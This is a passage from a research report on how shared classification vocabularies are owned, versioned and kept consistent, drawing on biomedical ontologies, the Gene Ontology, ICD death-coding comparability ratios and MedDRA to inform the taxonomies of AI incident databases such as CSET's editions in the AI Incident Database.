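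Label matching misses duplicates with different names, such as "cardiac muscle" and "myocardium". In an earlier test on anatomy ontologies, a less strict version found 65% of the true matches, so this one probably found a smaller share. Ghazvinian and colleagues therefore treat their overlap figure as a minimum.

However, some of the pairs it finds aren't duplicates. The mouse and human anatomy ontologies both contain "lung", but the two terms refer to different organs. This matters because anatomy had the most overlap of any subject. Cross-references also make the figures harder to interpret. A frog body part that cross-references the zebrafish part of the same name counts as reuse, while a similar pair without a cross-reference counts as overlap, even though the terms refer to different body parts in both cases.

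In March 2010 the Foundry announced its first six full members: GO and ontologies of chemicals, proteins, observable qualities, frog anatomy and zebrafish anatomy. They had only 135 overlapping terms, and 109 of those were between the frog and zebrafish ontologies. Just 12 of GO's 29,983 terms overlapped with another member's.

The six ontologies had also hardly borrowed from one another, so these numbers are not clear evidence that the rule succeeded. All 179 cases of reuse were cross-references from frog anatomy to zebrafish anatomy. Ghazvinian and colleagues called the group "low-hanging fruit", because its members mostly covered separate subjects and none had needed to drop its own terms in favour of another's. The result supports dividing up a field clearly at the start, but it doesn't show that groups can be persuaded to give up competing definitions.

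### Later measurements across BioPortal

Kamdar, Tudorache and Musen (2016), in *A Systematic Analysis of Term Reuse and Term Overlap across Biomedical Ontologies*, studied a much larger collection, 377 ontologies with 5.7 million terms from the online repository BioPortal as of January 2015. Only 113 were Foundry members or candidates, so the study describes biomedical ontologies in general more than it tests the Foundry's rule.

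The matching method compared synonyms as well as labels and ignored word order. It could also link terms through a chain of matches. If "heart muscle" in one ontology matched a term in a second, and that term had a synonym matching "myocardium" in a third, all three terms went into the same group.

They then counted how many terms were surplus. If five ontologies each have a term for heart muscle, one would have been enough, so four are surplus. For *k* groups containing *n*₁, *n*₂, … *n*ₖ terms, in a collection of *N* terms, the formula is:

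overlap = (*n*₁ + *n*₂ + … + *n*ₖ − *k*) / *N*

Kamdar and colleagues put the overlap at roughly 25–31%, depending on which kinds of synonym they included. Using the same formula, they measured reuse at 6.6% for shared identifiers and 6.0% for cross-references. Reuse was 8.4% when measured with the codes that the Unified Medical Language System assigns to equivalent terms in different vocabularies. The developers of 156 of the ontologies had not reused any terms by identifier.

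Some of the overlap came from failed attempts to follow the rule. Developers copied an identifier from an old version of an ontology or gave it the wrong prefix, so software treated the borrowed term as a new one. The Basic Formal Ontology's 39 terms appeared under 101 identifiers. When Kamdar and colleagues removed properly reused terms from the overlap, about 18–22% remained. When they also removed the failed attempts, the figure fell to about 13–17%. Better software could therefore eliminate a noticeable share of the duplication without anyone agreeing on a definition.

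These figures are probably too high. Ignoring word order makes "second phalange of the third finger" the same as "third phalange of the second finger", and one bad synonym can join two unrelated groups. Kamdar and colleagues advise treating their estimates as an upper bound.

The overlap figures of 3% in 2010 and 25% in 2015 can't be used to measure growth, because the two studies used different ontologies, matching methods and formulas. The formula alone can make a large difference. Kamdar and colleagues had reported 14.4% overlap in an earlier study of BioPortal that compared only labels. When they applied the new formula to the same matches, the figure rose to 22.2%.

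Developers also don't always build on the terms they borrow. Ochs, Perl and colleagues (2017), in *An empirical analysis of ontology reuse in BioPortal*, looked at 355 ontologies and found that 197 reused content from others. Developers used borrowed terms to model their own in only 108 of those, as the Cell Ontology's developers do when they define a type of cell partly by its function in GO. This kind of reuse lets software connect knowledge from separate ontologies.

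### From advice to automated checks

For years the Foundry relied on volunteers to judge whether an ontology followed its principles. Jackson, Matentzoglu and colleagues (2021) write in *OBO Foundry in 2021* that human review was hard to standardise and didn't scale. They turned most of the principles into automated tests and published the results on the OBO Dashboard, which has a row for each ontology and a column for each principle.

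Jackson and colleagues used the same tests to compare errors in 223 ontologies in November 2019, before they announced the Dashboard, and in July 2020. They found a statistically significant fall (*p* = 0.0005). There was no comparison group, so other causes are possible, but several maintainers began fixing the listed problems after the announcement.

The tests are much better at checking paperwork than at checking orthogonality:

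| Principle | What the software checked in 2021 | What still needed human judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Scope (5) | Whether the ontology declares a subject, and which others declare the same one | Whether its terms stay within that subject or duplicate existing ones |
| Collaboration (10) | Nothing | Whether its developers work with neighbouring projects |
| Contact person (11) | Whether the registry has a name and email address | Whether that person replies |

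In May 2021, all 175 active ontologies passed the test for a contact person, but only 19 passed the test for written definitions, which required a distinct definition for every term.

The Foundry has gradually attached consequences to Dashboard results. By 2021 a new ontology had to pass the Dashboard before anyone would review it, according to a conference poster by the OBO Foundry (2021). Passing became mandatory for existing ontologies in January 2024, but the penalty is mild. Those that fail stay on the Foundry's homepage, listed below the ones that pass and with a grey background. In mid-2024 only about half of all ontologies passed the versioning test. The most common reason for failing was that the web address of a release didn't work.

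According to the OBO Foundry's *FAQ*, an ontology can pass with warnings as long as it has no errors. The OBO Foundry's *Dashboard Report* (2025) for the ontology OBA, for instance, shows a pass despite 18 missing definitions. Individual reports now give the percentage of entities that an ontology reuses, but this figure doesn't show how many of the remaining terms duplicate those in other ontologies.

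A submission in 2025 exposed this gap. The proposed ontology covered experimental measurements, study purposes and treatments. A reviewer who knew the field recommended rejecting it because of "massive overlap in scope for the whole ontology", according to the OBO Foundry's minutes for 19 August. The technical tests had missed the overlap because the submission reused nothing from earlier ontologies, so it had no borrowed identifiers to misuse. Such an ontology may produce fewer errors in automated tests than one whose developers tried to reuse existing terms. By October the committee was waiting for the results of a label-matching check on another submission, which should catch the more obvious cases of duplication.

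### The arguments for and against a single owner

The main argument for the rule is that it lets people combine ontologies. *Integrating phenotype ontologies across multiple species* describes the aim as dividing biology rationally, so that researchers can describe something complex with terms from several ontologies. The rule also saves work, since one team corrects a definition and everyone else can import the correction. In the earlier example of voice-cloning scams, if two incident databases both borrowed "impersonation fraud" from a single taxonomy, a researcher could find all the cases with one search, though the databases' annotators might still apply the definition differently.

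Defining each term in only one place can cause delays. A group that needs a term this week has to wait for another group, which may be short of time and have other priorities. None of the studies of reuse measured how long such requests take, but the committee's own work has been slowed partly by a shortage of volunteer time. An ontology for modelling how drugs move through the body was under review in mid-2024, and the committee didn't agree to accept it until 28 October 2025, after its developers had made several rounds of changes and its reviewer had repeatedly run out of time. A month later the committee cancelled a meeting because nobody had volunteered to chair it. Putting temporary terms in a separate module would reduce the harm from delay, provided someone later replaces them with the owner's version.

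A more basic objection is that a single owner can impose one point of view. The Foundry's developers have partly addressed this. In 2025 they introduced a way to record the label a particular community prefers, since groups of disease specialists often use different names for the same disease. Mondo's editors place a disease under several parents so that clinicians and geneticists can each find it where they expect it. These methods work when people agree on what a term covers but disagree about its name or its place in the hierarchy.

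They don't help when people disagree about what belongs in the category. Suppose a regulator counts an AI incident as "serious" only if someone dies or goes to hospital, while a charity includes lasting psychological distress. Orthogonality doesn't require them to share a definition, because these are different categories and can have separate identifiers. But each group then has to accept a more specific label, such as "serious physical incident", and both may want to keep the simpler "serious incident". Ghazvinian and colleagues suggested the same remedy for anatomy, where two terms called "lung" would become "mouse lung" and "human lung".

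Developers who borrow terms also depend on someone continuing to maintain the source ontology. When Jackson and colleagues looked for the people responsible for 201 ontologies in 2018, they found that 45 of the ontologies were obsolete and another 6 had no identifiable contact. Even a popular source may be retired. In 2010, developers of eight other ontologies borrowed from the Common Anatomy Reference Ontology, more than from any other ontology in the study by Ghazvinian and colleagues. In August 2025, the Foundry's committee was dealing with a request to mark that ontology as obsolete.

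Open licences only partly protect borrowers when an ontology is abandoned. Anyone may copy it, but the Foundry's Principle 1 forbids distributing an altered version under the original name or with the original identifiers. Someone who wants to maintain it but can't reach the owner may therefore have to issue new identifiers, and every borrower would have to switch to them. An orderly handover is far better, and the Foundry requires developers who adopt a term from another ontology to record which ontology now defines it, so that users can trace the change. The contact person's duty to find a successor also supports an orderly handover, but it helps little if that person leaves suddenly.

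The evidence is strongest for the less demanding parts of the rule. Declaring a scope and borrowing terms by identifier are practical, since developers of many independent ontologies do both, and ontologies with separate subjects overlap very little. Naming a contact takes almost no effort, though these studies didn't test whether it leads to faster replies. The evidence is much weaker for requiring that no two ontologies define the same thing. Even the Foundry's candidates didn't come close to meeting that requirement, and the studies measured how far developers complied, not whether compliance gave researchers better results.

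For AI incidents, defining each term in only one place would be easier if the work were divided by subject, with one group defining types of harm and another defining industries or kinds of AI system. Competing taxonomies of harm are more like the anatomy ontologies. Their categories have similar names and related meanings, and their owners have reasons to keep them separate, so recording mappings between them may be more realistic than giving one owner control of the terms.

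## What happens to old records and trends when the categories change?

Even shared definitions occasionally have to change, and each change leaves behind records that annotators classified under the old version. Editors can re-annotate those records to fit the new categories, or leave them alone and estimate how much the change altered the totals. The Gene Ontology's curators mostly re-annotate. Statisticians who count causes of death estimate, because a country can't easily reread decades of death certificates. Drug safety databases, the closest medical equivalent of AI incident databases, use both methods.

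### Why the Gene Ontology withdraws so many terms

Between November 2022 and July 2025, GO's editors withdrew 4,173 terms, mostly from two of its three branches. Counts from Aleksander and colleagues imply that editors withdrew about 13% of the terms for molecular functions and 9% of those for biological processes, but only 2% of those for places in the cell.

Most of these withdrawals came from reviews of whole branches of the ontology, work to which the project has given more resources over the past five years. Few seem to reflect discoveries that overturned earlier biology. For most of its history, GO grew term by term, as curators requested whatever terms they seemed to need for the paper they were reading. The editors are now removing terms that duplicate others, have few or inconsistent annotations, or complicate the structure unnecessarily.

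Some of the withdrawn terms described what happens when an experimenter disturbs a gene, rather than the gene's normal role. Others, such as "histone H2A acetylation", were listed as biological processes but described a single molecular function. The editors also withdrew long compound terms whose meaning curators can now express by linking simpler terms, and terms for chemical reactions that don't occur in living things. They withdrew more than 1,000 terms from the enzyme branch alone.

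An incident database whose editors have added categories on request for a few years might need a similar clean-up.

The total number of annotations doesn't show most of this activity. GO's experimentally supported annotations grew by about 138,000 over the period, but this is the net increase after curators removed or replaced others. Huntley, Sawford and colleagues work on UniProt, a large protein database that supplies many of GO's annotations. In *Understanding how and why the Gene Ontology and its annotations evolve* (2014), they emphasise that a removed annotation wasn't necessarily wrong. Curators often replace a correct annotation because a more precise term has become available.

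### What software can move and what needs a person

The GO term "apoptosis inhibitor activity" was easy to replace. Apoptosis is the orderly process by which a cell destroys itself. GO listed the term as a molecular function, but the editors decided that it described a biological process and withdrew it in favour of "negative regulation of apoptotic process". According to Huntley and colleagues, the new term was right for every gene product annotated with the old one, so all the annotations could move together. But someone had to check that the new term fitted them all first, and if a replacement might cause errors, the editors ask curators to choose a new term for each annotation.

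Withdrawing "methylated histone binding", "acetylated histone binding" and related terms was harder. Histones are the proteins that DNA winds around, and cells control genes partly by adding chemical marks to them. The old terms recorded only that a protein attached to a marked histone, not whether it added, removed or recognised the marks. GO's editors created separate terms for these "writers", "erasers" and "readers", and curators reviewed more than 2,000 annotations by hand.

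Software can do more when the record already contains the information it needs. UniProt's automatic methods sometimes predict that a viral protein is found in the "cytoplasm", the material that fills a cell. Viruses have no cytoplasm, so the correct term is "host cell cytoplasm". Because each record names the species, a program can find the viral proteins and substitute the right term. Similarly, an incident database could automatically divide "vehicle accident" into car accidents and drone accidents if annotators had already recorded the type of vehicle in another field.

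Programs can also safely move records to a broader category, as in the earlier example of synthetic media misuse. GO calls the principle behind this the true-path rule, and UniProt's partners have used it to correct their predictions. One prediction rule assigned a term for a group of mitochondrial enzymes to a whole family of proteins. Some of those proteins were bacterial, and bacteria don't have mitochondria. Switching to the parent term, which doesn't mention mitochondria, made the prediction correct for the whole family but less detailed for the non-bacterial proteins.

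Adding a new top-level category creates the most work. When editors split an existing category, they know to reread the records in it. But if they add "environmental harm" to a taxonomy with no similar category, relevant incidents could be anywhere in the database. A keyword search will find some of them. Until someone has checked the remaining records, a count of zero for the years before the category existed is not evidence that no such incidents occurred.

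| Change to the taxonomy | What software can do | What a person must do |
|---|---|---|
| A new category replaces an old one and covers the same things | Move every record | Confirm in advance that the coverage is the same |
| Editors withdraw a narrow category and keep the broader one above it | Move every record up | Restore the lost detail, if anyone needs it |
| Editors split a category by something another field already records | Assign each record using that field | Check missing or doubtful entries |
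| Editors split a category by something no field records | List the affected records | Reread them |
| Editors add a narrower category | Keep the old annotations, which are still true | Find the records that fit the narrower one |
| Editors add a new top-level category | Suggest likely records | Look for others throughout the database |

Changing the links between terms also affects existing annotations, because software uses those links to generate some of them. GO once linked a transcription factor's function of binding to specific stretches of DNA with the process of copying DNA into RNA. Any protein annotated with the function automatically received an annotation for the process. In November 2011 the editors concluded that the link didn't always hold and removed it. This eliminated roughly 2,500 annotations, 18% of those that the GO Consortium had inferred in this way. Software could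 remove them without affecting the annotations that curators had made directly, because GO distinguishes between the two. A database that automatically files every "fraud" incident under "financial loss" should keep the same distinction, in case its editors later decide that some frauds cause no financial loss.

### What the review costs

Neither Aleksander and colleagues nor Huntley and colleagues report how many hours curators spend on reviews, how many people do the work or what it costs, so an incident database can't use either account to budget per annotation. If each of the 2,000 histone annotations took ten minutes, which is an assumption, one person would have needed about 330 hours, or two months of full-time work, for one small part of the ontology.

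The available figures show that curators' time is scarce. In late 2013 the GO Consortium provided over 200 million annotations, about 99% of them automatic. About 31 million proteins had only automatic annotations, while about 264,000 also had manual ones. The editors decide which part of the ontology to improve next based partly on outside funding for particular subjects and partly on members' interests and expertise, so parts that attract no funder may wait longer.

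### How a new release alters later analyses

In an enrichment analysis, the number of genes expected to carry a term by chance depends on how many carry it overall, so the expected number changes whenever curators add or remove annotations.

Suppose an organism has 20,000 genes, 400 of which are annotated with the term for a certain function. In a list of 200 genes that are active in a tumour, chance alone would produce 200 × 400 / 20,000 = 4 genes with the term, but a biologist finds 12. Curators then work through a backlog of papers and add the term to another 600 genes, 6 of which are on the list. The list now has 18 genes with the term, compared with 10 expected by chance, so the ratio of observed to expected has fallen from 3 to 1.8. This weakens the evidence that the function matters in the tumour, even though the tumour has not changed and every annotation is correct.

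Re-annotation can also make results more informative. Curators used a revised set of terms for heart development to add almost 30,000 annotations to 4,000 proteins. Huntley and colleagues report that enrichment analyses identified more specific terms after the project than before it. Aleksander and colleagues describe a comparison between the full set of annotations for human genes and a smaller, expert-reviewed set. The smaller set produced dramatically fewer enriched terms, but the biologically relevant ones still appeared.

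These comparisons show that the choice of annotations can change a result substantially. But people who build GO made the comparisons, which tested deliberate improvements, so they are weak evidence of how much an ordinary release would change a typical study's results. Aleksander and colleagues expect the largest effects in the areas that editors have revised most, but don't estimate how often a published conclusion would change. A researcher can check whether a particular conclusion changes by running the same gene list against two archived releases.

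Annotation counts can change suddenly for reasons unrelated to the ontology. In April 2013 one supplier, Ensembl Plants, suspended its annotations for several species while it installed a new quality check, and about 125,000 annotations were missing from UniProt's file until July. In November 2011 an update to the file that matches rat genes to proteins removed about 20,000 annotations. Anyone plotting annotations over time would have seen a sharp drop and might have blamed a change in the terms. UniProt announces substantial changes in its release notes, and Huntley and colleagues urge researchers to read them.

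### Counting the same deaths under two classifications

National statistics offices have an alternative that takes less work than reclassifying every old record. They classify one set of records under both the old and new systems, then use the difference between the results to adjust earlier totals.

This method was developed for the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which governments use to count causes of death. The ICD has been revised roughly every ten years since 1900, and the United States has published comparisons between revisions since at least the fifth. It used the ninth revision, ICD-9, for deaths from 1979 to 1998 and switched to ICD-10 in 1999. The switch raised the number of categories from about 5,000 to about 8,000 and changed some of the rules for applying them.

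Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001), in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, measured the effect of the switch. They took death certificates from 1996, which already had ICD-9 codes, and classified them again under ICD-10, mostly with software. Their preliminary results covered 1,852,671 of that year's 2,314,690 deaths, or 80%. For each cause they calculated a comparability ratio:

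comparability ratio = deaths assigned to the cause under ICD-10 / deaths assigned to it under ICD-9

A ratio of 1 means the total stayed the same. A ratio below 1 means the new revision assigns fewer deaths to the cause, and a ratio above 1 means it assigns more.

| Cause of death | Deaths under ICD-9 | Deaths under ICD-10 | Ratio | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza and pneumonia | 72,371 | 50,526 | 0.698 | Coders more often treat pneumonia as the result of another illness |
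| Septicaemia (blood poisoning) | 17,791 | 21,258 | 1.195 | Coders choose it over pneumonia, and septic shock now belongs to it |
| Alzheimer's disease | 19,121 | 29,707 | 1.554 | Less definite wording, such as "Alzheimer's-type dementia", now counts |
| Suicide | 18,422 | 18,352 | 0.996 | Almost no change |

The number of deaths attributed to pneumonia fell by almost a third because ICD-10 changed a rule for choosing between causes. A death certificate often lists several conditions, but the main statistics count only the underlying cause, the disease or injury that started the chain of events leading to death. ICD-10 lengthened the list of illnesses that can lead to pneumonia, so if a certificate mentions both pneumonia and a stroke, coders are now more likely to count the stroke. Incident databases that record one main harm per incident have similar rules, written or unwritten, and changing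 those rules could shift the counts just as much, even if every definition stayed the same.

Statisticians multiply an earlier count by the ratio to make it comparable with later ones. The United States recorded 91,871 deaths from influenza and pneumonia in 1998 and 63,686 in 1999, an apparent fall of 30.7%. Multiplying the 1998 figure by 0.6982 gives 64,144, so the real fall was about 0.7%. Once Anderson and colleagues also allowed for the population's age, an apparent 32.1% drop in the death rate became a drop of 2.9%.

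Reclassifying the 1996 deaths also changed the ranking of leading causes. Alzheimer's disease moved from outside the top ten to eighth place, and chronic liver disease dropped off the list. A health department that used such a ranking to set priorities could have reached different conclusions from the same deaths.

Other governments have adopted the method. Statistics Canada's *Comparability of ICD-10 and ICD-9 for Mortality Statistics in Canada* describes the agency's first study of this kind, which coded Canadian deaths from 1999 under both revisions. To adjust old counts, local users need only multiply them by published ratios. The Wisconsin Department of Health Services' *ICD-10/ICD-9 Comparability Ratios for 113 Selected Causes of Death* tells readers to multiply the state's 317 septicaemia deaths in 1998 by 1.19, which gives about 377.

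Double classification can be a lot of work for the organisation that does it. The software rejected more than 450,000 certificates, and staff had coded only 13,703 of those by hand when Anderson and colleagues published their preliminary results. They say the whole move to ICD-10, including new software and training, took a team of epidemiologists, statisticians, programmers and coding specialists more than seven years.

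### The same calculation for AI incidents

Suppose an incident database narrows its category "discrimination" at the start of 2026. To measure the effect, its editors choose 200 older incidents at random and classify each one under both definitions. They find that 80 fit the old definition and 60 fit the new one, so the comparability ratio is 60 / 80 = 0.75. If the database recorded 120 cases of discrimination in 2025 under the old definition, the comparable figure under the new one is 120 × 0.75 = 90.

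A different random sample would have given a slightly different ratio. The size of this sampling error depends on how many incidents moved in each direction, which the totals of 80 and 60 don't reveal. Let *a* be the number of incidents that fit both definitions, *b* the number that fit only the old one and *c* the number that fit only the new one. The ratio *R* is then (*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b*), and a standard approximation for its error, of the type that Anderson and colleagues used, is:

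standard error of *R* ≈ √(*a*(1 − *R*)² + *bR*² + *c*) / (*a* + *b*)

If 55 incidents fit both definitions, 25 fit only the old one and 5 fit only the new one, the standard error is about 0.059. The 95% confidence interval, which extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, runs from 0.63 to 0.87. The adjusted count for 2025 could then be from 76 to 104.

That range is still too narrow for judging a trend, because the number of incidents also varies by chance from year to year. Anderson and colleagues include this second source of error when they compare death rates across revisions. If the editors treat the 120 cases in the same way, the range widens to between 69 and 111, so a count of 105 in 2026 would not be good evidence that discrimination had increased.

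The American study had far smaller errors because it was so large. For influenza and pneumonia, the 95% interval was 0.695 to 0.702. Rare causes had wider intervals. Syphilis, with 33 deaths under ICD-9 and 21 under ICD-10, had an interval of 0.40 to 0.87. Anderson and colleagues generally published no ratio if either count was below 20. By that standard, a sample of 200 incidents can support ratios only for categories that contain at least a tenth of the sample.

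Halving the error requires a sample four times as large, or 800 incidents in this example. AIID and AIAAIC each contributed fewer than 1,500 entries to the pooled study described earlier. To get precise ratios for more than a few categories, their editors would have to reclassify most of the database, and might as well reclassify the rest and have correct records. Sampling saves much more work in a database the size of AIM, which had over 7,000 entries in the same study. It also suits a small database whose editors need only a rough correction to its largest categories.

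### When a comparability ratio misleads

The method assumes that the records classified both ways behave like the rest. The American sample wasn't random, because it left out most certificates the software couldn't handle, including many for maternal deaths, deaths after surgery and rare diseases. Anderson and colleagues argued that this would seldom matter, because a heart disease death should be about as likely to stay in its category whether or not the software rejected the certificate. They withheld ratios for causes where the assumption looked doubtful, such as when the sample contained less than half of the year's deaths from that cause. An incident database would face a similar bias if its editors reclassified only the incidents with the most detailed press coverage.

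A ratio is also accurate only while the mix of cases inside a category stays the same. For Alzheimer's disease, the mix changed within two years. ICD-9 put doctors' less definite descriptions of the disease in a separate category, presenile dementia. Between 1996 and 1998, deaths in that category rose from 11,877 to 15,672, while those under Alzheimer's disease rose only from 21,397 to 22,725. ICD-10 put nearly all of these deaths in one category. The ratio for 1996 was 1.55, but Anderson and colleagues estimated that it would have been at least 1.69 for 1998 and might have reached 1.8 or 1.9 for 1999. Applying the 1996 ratio to the 1998 Alzheimer's count gives about 35,300 deaths, some 3,000 fewer than adding the two categories.

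This is probably the method's greatest weakness for AI incidents, since AI systems change much faster than the diseases people die of. A ratio calculated from 2022 incidents, before most people had used a language model, might be badly wrong for 2025. Editors can test for this by drawing separate samples from different years. If the ratio is 0.75 for one year and 0.60 for another, each year needs its own correction.

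Subgroups can differ for the same reason. The CDC, the US public health agency, warns that the national ratios may not be appropriate for a single age group, race or sex, because the mix of causes varies between groups. Anderson and colleagues extend the warning to individual states, so Wisconsin's adjusted septicaemia figure is less certain than multiplying by the ratio makes it look. A ratio based on all AI incidents could likewise be wrong for incidents in hospitals.

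Small changes to the coding rules can make a ratio obsolete. ICD-10 originally counted a death as a motor vehicle accident only if the certificate made clear that a motor vehicle was involved, which gave a ratio of 0.853. American officials then decided that an accident on a road or highway was enough. The ratio rose to 0.975, so the apparent fall shrank from about 15% to 2.5%. Users had to know which version of the rule their data followed, because some states might already have released figures without the change.

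A category can have a ratio near 1 even when deaths moved in and out of it, because movements in opposite directions cancel out. Kidney cancer had 9,521 deaths under both revisions, yet Anderson and colleagues found that nearly every specific type of cancer had gained some deaths and lost others. This doesn't matter to a researcher who only wants the total, but one who wants to study individual cases can't tell from the ratio which records moved.

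Changing the categories can also distort comparisons between groups. *The impact on relative risk estimates of inconsistencies between ICD-9 and ICD-10* used 2,296,922 deaths coded under both revisions to estimate sensitivity, the share of deaths belonging in a category that the coding puts there. The estimates ranged from 0.26 to 1.00 across causes of death. The paper's numerical examples show that a comparison of risks can be badly wrong if most deaths in one group are coded under ICD-9 and most in the other under ICD-10.

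A change of taxonomy could easily create a false difference between types of AI system. Suppose that physical harm occurs in 10% of incidents with older systems and in 10% of those with language models. Annotators record only half of these cases under a database's old taxonomy, but all of them under its new one. They classified 80% of the older systems' incidents under the old taxonomy, but only 20% of the language models' incidents, since most of those happened later. The recorded rate of physical harm would be 6% for older systems and 9% for language models. This difference would arise entirely because the incidents occurred at different times and were therefore classified under different taxonomies.

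Finally, multiplying old counts can't create a history for a category that had no earlier equivalent. Anderson and colleagues matched ICD-9 codes to the headings on the new list of causes where they could, but some headings had no match. For those, as for a new top-level category of AI harm, the only way to extend the series backwards is to look at the old records.

### How drug safety databases handle new versions

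The Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA) is the standard vocabulary for reports of suspected side effects from medicines and vaccines. Like AI incident reports, these reports describe events that somebody noticed and chose to submit, often with incomplete information. MedDRA has five levels. The lowest contains very specific terms that coders match to a reporter's words, and the highest contains 27 broad classes, most of them based on parts of the body.

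New versions of MedDRA appear on 1 March and 1 September each year, according to *The role of MedDRA in global pharmacovigilance and public health during COVID-19* (O'Hare, Ibrahim and Revelle, 2025), written by staff of the organisation that maintains it. *Medical Coding Dictionary Management Maintenance* (SCDM, 2024), a guide for people who manage clinical trial data, explains that the maintainers switched from quarterly to twice-yearly releases after version 4.0 in June 2001. They recognised users' concern that frequent updates, and the recoding and reanalysis that followed, required overwhelming resources. How often the vocabulary could change therefore depended partly on how much work its users could absorb.

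Any MedDRA user can request a change, and medical reviewers assess each request. For the September 2022 release, the maintenance organisation processed 1,083 requests, of which it approved 871, rejected 210 and postponed 2 (MedDRA MSSO, 2022). Every download includes a report of what has changed since the previous version. An online tool also compares any two versions, so a company that skipped several releases can get a single list of the differences.

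The fixed schedule has an emergency exception. The version of 1 March 2020 contained no terms for COVID-19, so the maintainers issued a special release in April that added 68. They added 61 more in September and kept adding others until 2023. Unless someone recoded the earlier reports, a chart of COVID-19 reports by specific term would therefore begin in April 2020, months after the disease began to spread.

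When a MedDRA term falls out of use, the maintainers flag it as "non-current" and keep it at the lowest level of the hierarchy instead of deleting it. Oracle's *Use the MedDRA Browser*, a software manual, explains that users should stop choosing these terms, which may be vague, outdated or misspelt, but can still use them to retrieve and analyse historical data. The US National Library of Medicine, which includes MedDRA in a larger collection of vocabularies, gives non-current terms their own code so that software can distinguish them from current ones. The OBO Foundry, by contrast, cuts an obsolete term's links to the rest of the hierarchy, which can hide old records from a search.

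Analysts can also update their searches instead of the records. MedDRA includes standard queries, which are lists of all the terms relevant to a condition. The COVID-19 query, released in September 2020, covers infections, tests and exposure to the virus. Its narrow version returns fewer irrelevant reports, and its broad version misses fewer relevant ones. O'Hare and colleagues note that users were advised to choose their date range carefully, particularly for cases reported after late 2019. For an AI incident database, a published query could tell researchers which old and new categories to combine when they count, say, impersonation fraud. But it wouldn't separate different kinds of incident that had been recorded under one overly broad category.

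Companies that do recode can automate part of the work. Veeva's *Bulk Recode MedDRA-Coded Terms*, the manual for a widely used type of drug safety software, says that the program automatically updates cases when a term has only moved within the hierarchy. For non-current terms, users can preview and check the proposed changes before applying them, and the program keeps a log. Users can also select cases by status, and the program records the MedDRA version before and after recoding.

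Regulators need everyone to switch to a new version at about the same time because they exchange reports electronically. The Danish Medicines Agency's *Guidance on MedDRA version upgrade* (2007, updated March 2026) asks the parties to coordinate the date they adopt each version, but gives no instructions about recoding older reports. *When to Up-Version Your MedDRA and WHODrug Dictionaries*, from Precision for Medicine, a company that helps to run clinical trials, leaves the decision to upgrade with the trial's sponsor, who must weigh the trial's aims and timetable. It warns that when a dictionary's structure changes, the largest expense is the time needed to recode every originally reported term.

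That recoding is possible because the databases keep the reporter's own words beside the code. If a patient described "a tight band around my chest", a coder can reread the phrase and choose a better term without having to find the patient. AIID's editors can also reread the reports attached to each incident, though these may lack the facts needed to apply a new category.

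## How are the taxonomies used in the AI Incident Database versioned, owned and kept up?

AIID's editors write the incident records, but outside groups contribute most of the taxonomies used to classify them. AIID deliberately hosts several taxonomies, and under the terms in its *List of taxonomies*, contributors remain responsible for their own. Two have been in use for years: the AI Harm Taxonomy from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, and the Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy. Annotators took unusual care over both. But CSET replaced the first edition of its taxonomy without linking it to the second, then stopped annotating in 2024. In September 2024, neither taxonomy covered more than three in ten of AIID's incidents.

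### CSET's test for an AI harm

Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, set out four elements that must all be present:

1. an entity, such as a person, a company or a place, experienced
2. a harm, or a reasonable chance of one,
3. that follows directly from the behaviour of
4. an AI system.

In 2017 a driverless metro train in Delhi hit a wall because staff had not applied its brakes after a maintenance check. The train used AI, but the AI's behaviour didn't cause the crash, so this was not an AI harm. In 2018 a self-driving Uber hit and killed a pedestrian in Arizona. This was an AI harm, because the car's model was slow to recognise a person crossing away from a junction. A formula that underestimated the risk of kidney disease in Black patients doesn't meet the fourth element, because CSET's definition of AI excludes statistical and rule-based algorithms.

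CSET divides harms into tangible and intangible. Tangible harm, such as a broken arm, a damaged car or lost income, is material, so an outsider can verify it. Intangible harm usually can't be observed directly. When CSET applied the taxonomy to AIID, it tracked three kinds of intangible harm: detrimental content such as misinformation, differential treatment based on a protected characteristic such as race, and violations of rights or democratic norms.

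The team also classified incidents that fail the four-part test, and the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* give both sets of counts. Of the 15 incidents in education, only 6 meet CSET's definition of AI harm. Of the 43 involving differential treatment by race, 37 do. Readers can see how much the definition changes the counts, and those who disagree with it can use the larger set.

### Where annotators disagreed

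Two CSET annotators classified each incident independently. Colleagues then reviewed the results, and the team checked a random selection before publication. AIID also has separate fields for individual annotators, such as those listed in *CSETv1_Annotator-1*. Keeping the separate answers is good practice because researchers can use them to calculate inter-annotator agreement (how often independent annotators choose the same category) and find the questions that cause the most disagreement. Neither Hoffmann and Frase nor Paeth and colleagues report an agreement rate.

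Annotators agreed most readily about deaths and disagreed more often about intangible harm. In one incident, a Scottish football club's AI-controlled camera broadcasting a match kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would call this a disappointment for viewers, while others would say the fans or the referee suffered emotional distress.

CSET's team tried to reduce such differences by having annotators answer eight simpler questions before judging whether harm was to be expected in the setting. These included whether physical objects were involved, whether the setting was entertainment, and whether the event was a test under controlled conditions. The questions helped, but for intangible harms the team dropped the distinction between harm that had happened and harm that merely could have, because press reports seldom contained enough detail to tell them apart.

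### What changed between the two editions

AIID launched the first edition of CSET's taxonomy, now called CSETv0, in July 2021. *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents* (McGregor, 2021) reports that Georgetown students had applied it to every incident then in the database. The second edition, CSETv1, was closer to a new taxonomy than a revision. The table compares the main fields, using the definitions in the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* and in the annotator fields for CSETv1. The last column shows whether, by the tests from the previous section, an answer recorded under CSETv0 would still be true under CSETv1.

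| Subject | First edition | Second edition | Could the old answers carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Five levels, from negligible to critical | No overall scale, but counts of deaths and injuries | No |
| Type of harm | One list, including financial, physical and psychological harm | Separate assessments of tangible harm and three kinds of intangible harm | Partly, after review |
| Whether harm occurred | Harm caused, near miss or unclear | Event, near miss or issue, for tangible harm only | For some tangible harms, after review |
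| Deaths | Yes or no | Number | "No" becomes zero, but "yes" needs a number |
| Autonomy | High, medium or low | Level 1, 2 or 3, with 1 the most autonomous | Probably |
| Intent | Whether the system acted as someone responsible for it expected | Whether someone developed or deployed it to do harm | No |
| Sector | The primary sector | One or more sectors | Yes, but other sectors may be missing |
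| Public sector | Includes running public goods, such as public transport | Only what government controls and operates | "No" carries over, but "yes" needs checking |
| Type of failure | Specification, robustness or assurance | No equivalent | No |
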